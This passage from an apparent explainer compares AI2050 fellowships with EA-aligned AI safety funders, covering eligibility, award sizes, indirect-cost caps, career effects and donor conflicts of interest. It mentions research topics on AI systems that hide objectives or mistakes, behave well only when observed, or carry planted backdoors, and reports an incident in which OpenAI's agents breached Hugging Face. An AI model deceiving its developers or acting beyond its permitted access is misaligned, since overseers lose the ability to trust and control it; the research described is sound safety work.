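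Leech and colleagues call the choice between current and future risks a "false dichotomy". They argue that aligning today's systems probably gives researchers the best feedback available for aligning stronger ones. A tool that reliably finds hidden objectives would help both a company worried about sabotage and a researcher worried about a system that resists control.

Reliability research is more likely to help with advanced AI if its methods still work on a system that has learned to look safe. A check based on observed behaviour, such as Bach's, can catch a system that makes mistakes, but might pass one that behaves well only when observed. Gleave's project addresses this problem more directly by building models that hide something.

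The evidence favours the reply for individual projects. Grosse and Gleave both won fellowships for work on problems that concern people worried about catastrophic AI, using methods that would also be useful to companies now. The evidence is much weaker for the programme as a whole. About twice as many fellows meet the wide rule as the narrow one, which could reflect pressure from the funder or the interests of the academics it considers. Nominations are private, so outsiders cannot see which projects researchers softened or never proposed.

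Comparing fellows' papers from before and after their awards would be a better test. For now, a nominee who works on catastrophic risks has little reason to hide that.

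## How does AI2050 compare with funders linked to effective altruism?

EA-aligned funders usually require applicants to write about catastrophic risk, which is optional for AI2050 nominees. These funders also accept applications, so researchers don't have to wait for a nomination. Researchers rarely have to choose between the two sources, and at least two AI2050 fellows lead organisations that received EA-aligned funding before the fellowship.

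Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of these funders. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for them.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make small grants to individuals, no longer takes applications, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. The new fund has a similar remit but a different team, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*.

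Only EA Funds has "EA" in its name. Coefficient's call for technical research and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 announcement do not use the term, and neither funder requires applicants to share the movement's views. But the movement's website lists Coefficient's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* as a way to become more involved in EA. An academic who wants to avoid any association with the movement would have to check a funder's donors and staff as well as its name.

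### Terms and applications

The Coefficient column below describes the funder's 2025 call for technical safety research. The call has closed, but it is the best guide to what Coefficient offers academics.

| | AI2050 | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to get in | Private nomination | Open call, starting with a 300-word outline | Rolling application, considered in the next round | Application at any time |
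| Who is eligible | Mostly academics, from postdoctoral level up | Academics, graduate students, nonprofits and founders of new groups | Charities, university labs and some companies | Individuals and organisations with new projects |
| Typical size and length | About $450,000 (early career, estimated) or $1 million (senior), over 3 years | $50,000 to $5 million; single projects of 6 months to 2 years | No standard size or length; $20 million to $40 million across all 2026 rounds | $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000; no standard length |
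| Time to decision | Not published | 2 weeks for the outline, then about 2 months from the full proposal | 6 to 8 months for a round | No promised time yet |
| Cap on indirect costs | Nothing by default; at most 10% of the total if agreed | 10% of direct costs | None stated | None stated |
| Case to make | Benefit to society | Less risk from misaligned AI | Humanity's survival and flourishing | Mainly less catastrophic risk |

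Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40 million in five months, all of it on AI safety, according to its *Request for Proposals*. That is more than twice the sum announced for the 2026 AI2050 cohort. Coefficient Giving listed 21 research areas and invited applications even from people who had barely thought about them.

Coefficient still accepts applications for what it calls capacity-building, such as training and mentorship programmes. These grants average around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. A professor could use one for a summer school on alignment, but probably not to run a lab.

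At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an application usually needs a Speculation Grant to be evaluated. This fast grant also guarantees entry to the main round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. That figure isn't the success rate for all applicants, because it excludes applications that were never evaluated. Several labs at one university can apply separately, but an independent researcher needs a fiscal sponsor.

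The Transformative AI Fund suits smaller and earlier projects. It started with about $1 million, according to EA Funds, so it could make only a handful of grants at the top of its usual range before raising more. From 2017, its predecessor made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. That might pay for a pilot study or support a researcher for a few months between jobs.

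The old fund's managers are putting up to three quarters of its remaining balance mainly into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that also accepts individuals. According to *Closing the LTFF*, that round is expected to total $15 million to $25 million, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the funders. Further rounds should follow about every three months.

### Benefit to society or less catastrophic risk?

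A researcher may need to justify the same experiment differently to each funder. Suppose she wants to test whether coding agents hide their mistakes. She could argue in an AI2050 proposal that honest agents would let small hospitals build software they cannot afford today, but she would need to explain to Coefficient what the result implies about an AI system that hides its goals from its developers.

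In its call, Coefficient Giving raised concerns that AI agents with roughly human abilities might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and that today's safety techniques might stop working on systems far more capable than people. It warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their work to these concerns. Its separate call on AI governance excludes work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI".

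The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more flexible. Its 2026 round included one track on AI and concentrated power and another on using AI to help disempowered people, each with $2 million to $4 million. A researcher who studies unfair public algorithms could have applied to the second track without mentioning extinction.

Schmidt Sciences also asks for an argument about risk in its Trustworthy AI call, so AI2050 differs in this respect from most safety funding, including the Schmidts' other programs. A researcher whose work helps society but is only loosely connected to severe risks has a better case at AI2050 than at Coefficient. Either funder could suit someone who studies scheming AI systems.

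### How much of an award reaches the lab

Universities usually charge indirect costs as a percentage of direct costs, which are what the project itself spends. If a $300,000 award has to cover both, direct spending is $300,000 divided by one plus the rate:

- At 10%, it is $300,000 ÷ 1.10, or about $272,700.
- At 60%, it is $300,000 ÷ 1.60, or $187,500.

The difference is about $85,000, which could pay a postdoctoral researcher for roughly a year. Real budgets are more complicated because universities exempt some items, such as large equipment, from the charge.

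Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* uses the calculation above. Schmidt Sciences instead limits indirect costs to 10% of the total award, or $30,000 here, which leaves $270,000 for direct costs. The difference is small, but $30,000 is about 11% of $270,000, so a budget copied from a Schmidt proposal could exceed Coefficient's cap.

Schmidt Sciences' cap on indirect costs also covers AI2050 fellowships, since the policy applies to any funding the organisation recommends, according to its *FAQs*. The policy is stricter than the 10% in its open calls suggests, because an award covers no indirect costs unless the written agreement allows them. A fellow might therefore have the full $300,000 for research, while the university pays for the building and the grants office from other money.

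Some universities accept a funder's limit on indirect costs without much trouble. Boston University's *Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Reductions or Waivers, Guidelines on* allows a lower rate when the funder has an established written policy. Stanford's *Indirect (F&A) Cost Waivers* does not normally allow a waiver just because a funder wants to limit these costs on a particular award. A nominee at a university with such rules can send the grants office Schmidt Sciences' general policy to show that the limit is not a special request.

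A university can also refuse an award that pays reduced or no indirect costs. At the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the vice president for research may recommend doing so, according to UMBC's *Facilities and Administrative Cost Waivers*. If UMBC denies a reduction in indirect costs, its staff look for other options with the researcher.

As a compromise, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school have required at least 15% in indirect costs on foundation awards since November 2025, according to Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*. If a funder pays less, the professor has to cover the difference, which would be $45,000 on an award with $300,000 of direct spending and no indirect costs. The professor could use discretionary funds, or charge the award for part of a salary that Harvard would otherwise have paid. Waivers are possible but rare.

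Harvard exempts early career awards from overhead if the holder is untenured and within ten years of a PhD. The Early Career Fellowship appears to qualify, but a tenured Senior Fellow would have to find money to cover the overhead. Calling the award a gift would not help, because Harvard also charges 15% on gifts. Coefficient may agree to route money through a university's gift office, but this helps only if the university waives overhead on gifts.

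### The same people and similar projects

EA-aligned funders supported some of AI2050's best-known safety fellows before AI2050 did. In 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded Berkeley about $5.6 million over five years to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell became an AI2050 Senior Fellow in 2022. Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for AI Safety about $5.2 million in November 2022, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, joined AI2050's 2023 cohort.

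These grants went to organisations, so they are not directly comparable with a personal fellowship. But they show that Schmidt Sciences is willing to choose people whose groups already rely on EA-aligned money.

The two pools also overlap in subject. Coefficient starred its favourite topics in the 2025 call. One was planting hidden behaviours (backdoors) in models to test whether safety methods remove them, which is close to Adam Gleave's fellowship project. Another was estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by random testing, which is part of Roger Grosse's project.

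Gleave's fellowship began after that call, and Grosse's before it, so neither funder simply copied the other. Both draw on a small research community that already considered these problems important. A rejected proposal on such a topic may therefore need only a new opening and budget before it is sent to another funder, although the same reviewers could see it twice.

Two prominent cases cannot establish that an EA-aligned grant leads to an AI2050 nomination, since Russell was a leading AI researcher long before 2016. A smaller grant could still help someone publish the work that a nominator notices.

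### What each source does for a career

Comparing the funders' prestige is mostly guesswork. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Virginia published news stories about their 2026 fellows, so their press offices evidently regard the fellowship as an honour. Tenure committees may agree, because outside experts review the proposals and entry isn't open to anyone who fills in a form. But committees also notice large grants, and a $2 million Coefficient award that supports five students could impress them more than a fellowship worth a quarter of that.

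Some academics worry that EA money looks partisan to colleagues. Whether it does probably depends on the department. A computer science committee may care mainly about the papers, while colleagues who regard catastrophic AI risk as a distraction may be more likely to hold the funding against a researcher. Letters from respected researchers outside the movement are likely to help more than choosing a funder for its name.

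The funders' own terms are better evidence. Coefficient's 2025 call offered start-up money to new faculty and to people still looking for a faculty job. Those job seekers cannot arrange an AI2050 nomination. A new lab can also plan more easily around an application decided in two months than around a nomination.

AI2050 offers a broader network because its fellows come from many fields. At Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators rank projects and donors choose which evaluators to follow. The old Long-Term Future Fund deliberately used evaluators who spent most of their time on AI safety or related work. Applicants to these funds are more likely to become known among safety specialists, who may later offer them a job but seldom sit on tenure committees.

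Grantees' freedom to change direction is harder to compare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) generally does not track grantees after an award, although the organisation that sends the money may require reports. Schmidt Sciences prefers to make gifts in its Trustworthy AI programme because a short letter can replace a negotiated contract. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), recipients have used the money for students, conferences, software engineers and computing. AI2050 fellows may want to ask whether their agreement is as flexible, and whether it also pays one year at a time.

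None of these funders promises renewal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a new application for each round and brings in new evaluators every year. The Transformative AI Fund prefers projects that are just starting, so it is a poor source of long-term support for a lab. AI2050's three-year awards are long by comparison, but Schmidt Sciences' description of them does not mention a second term.

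A funder can also close. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers closed it after nine years because they wanted to do other work, even though donors' interest in AI safety was growing. *Closing the LTFF* also gives as a reason the legal and reputational risks that unusual grants, including some to individuals, created for the fund's parent organisation. A tenured professor could cope with losing a funder more easily than a postdoctoral researcher whose salary depends on the next grant.

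### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Donors on both sides have invested in the same AI company. Tallinn led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part, according to Anthropic's announcement of the round. Their participation does not show what each man owns today, but a researcher cannot avoid donors with links to the AI industry simply by choosing AI2050.

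Schmidt's influence on policy is another concern. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the US commission on AI and national security. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules, but someone who helps shape policy on an industry while investing in it may gain from his own advice.

In March 2025, Schmidt, Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that rival states could deter one another from seizing control through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If one state tried, others could sabotage its project, for example with a cyberattack. The three men also recommended keeping advanced AI chips away from terrorists and strengthening domestic chip production.

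Hendrycks was already a fellow before the paper, so it does not explain why he was selected. But it shows that a fellow can work on policy with the man who funds the programme, which gives a safety researcher unusual access to people in power. This could also make other fellows reluctant to criticise the strategy in public, though there is no evidence that any have held back.

AI2050's other co-chair, James Manyika, has held senior posts at Google, so a nominee who studies failures in Google's models might reasonably wonder who will read the proposal. Schmidt Sciences gives most of the assessment to staff and outside experts, which reduces the risk of a conflict of interest, and it expects fellows to publish their work. But its main page on the programme mentions no rule that a co-chair must step aside from decisions affecting his company, so a worried nominee may want to ask whether there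 is one.

The largest conflict on the EA side concerns Anthropic. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Much of the money has yet to reach charities because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

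Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is therefore coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Safety research that led to costly new rules for Anthropic could reduce the money available for more safety research.

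Moskovitz and Tuna have taken a step to avoid profiting personally from Anthropic. They moved their stake in the company to a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz also said that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", which suggests he is not trying to protect the company's share price.

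The transfer addresses personal gain, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, its budget will depend on Anthropic's value. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, a safety group that helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached another company, Hugging Face. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so that grant is weak evidence that EA-aligned donors would support equally tough scrutiny of Anthropic.

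The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to make its grantees less dependent on any one donor by matching what they raise elsewhere. An academic can get some of the same protection by combining funders and insisting on the right to publish. Adding AI2050 money to a Coefficient grant gives a lab a second source of funding if one funder changes its priorities, but the lab's finances are still tied to the AI industry.
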